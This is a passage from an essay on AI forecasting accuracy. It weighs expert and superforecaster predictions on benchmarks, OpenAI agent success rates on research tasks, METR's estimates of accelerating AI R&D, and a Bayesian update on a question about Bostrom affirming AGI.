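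Short-run skill may still be relevant despite this result. With 169 people, a real correlation of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed, and accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Many of the questions were about energy or weapons, so a person's total score is also weak evidence of how well they understand AI. But readers can't settle long-run questions by adopting the views of the most accurate forecasters, because those forecasters disagreed about as much as everyone else. Similarly, respondents with short and long timelines scored about equally well in the AI Digest survey.

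This is partly because a benchmark forecast doesn't cover how well scores translate into useful work. OpenAI's own figures suggest a large gap between the two. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. On METR's tests, by contrast, the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a week.

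Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, and success rates varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users. If researchers keep giving the agents harder tasks, the success rate will understate the models' improvement.

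Evidence from the same month surprised forecasters in the other direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A forecaster could therefore have predicted METR's chart exactly while overestimating agents' success on ordinary research tasks and underestimating the overall pace.

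Even a clear win on benchmarks would change a sensible reader's AGI forecast by only a limited amount. The tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a reader who trusted both groups equally would say 5%. If the reader then weighted the groups by their forecasts on the four AI benchmarks, and those results were unrelated, the odds would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 and the reader's forecast would rise to 8.9%. If the results all had one cause, the reader would count only one of them. The Olympiad result would favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1, and the forecast would rise to 7.3%. Both calculations assume that the group that was less wrong about benchmarks is also less wrong about AGI, which is in doubt.

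The Bostrom question will test that assumption directly, but probably only weakly. If he doesn't say yes, as both groups expect, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, a Bayes factor of about 1.09. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1.
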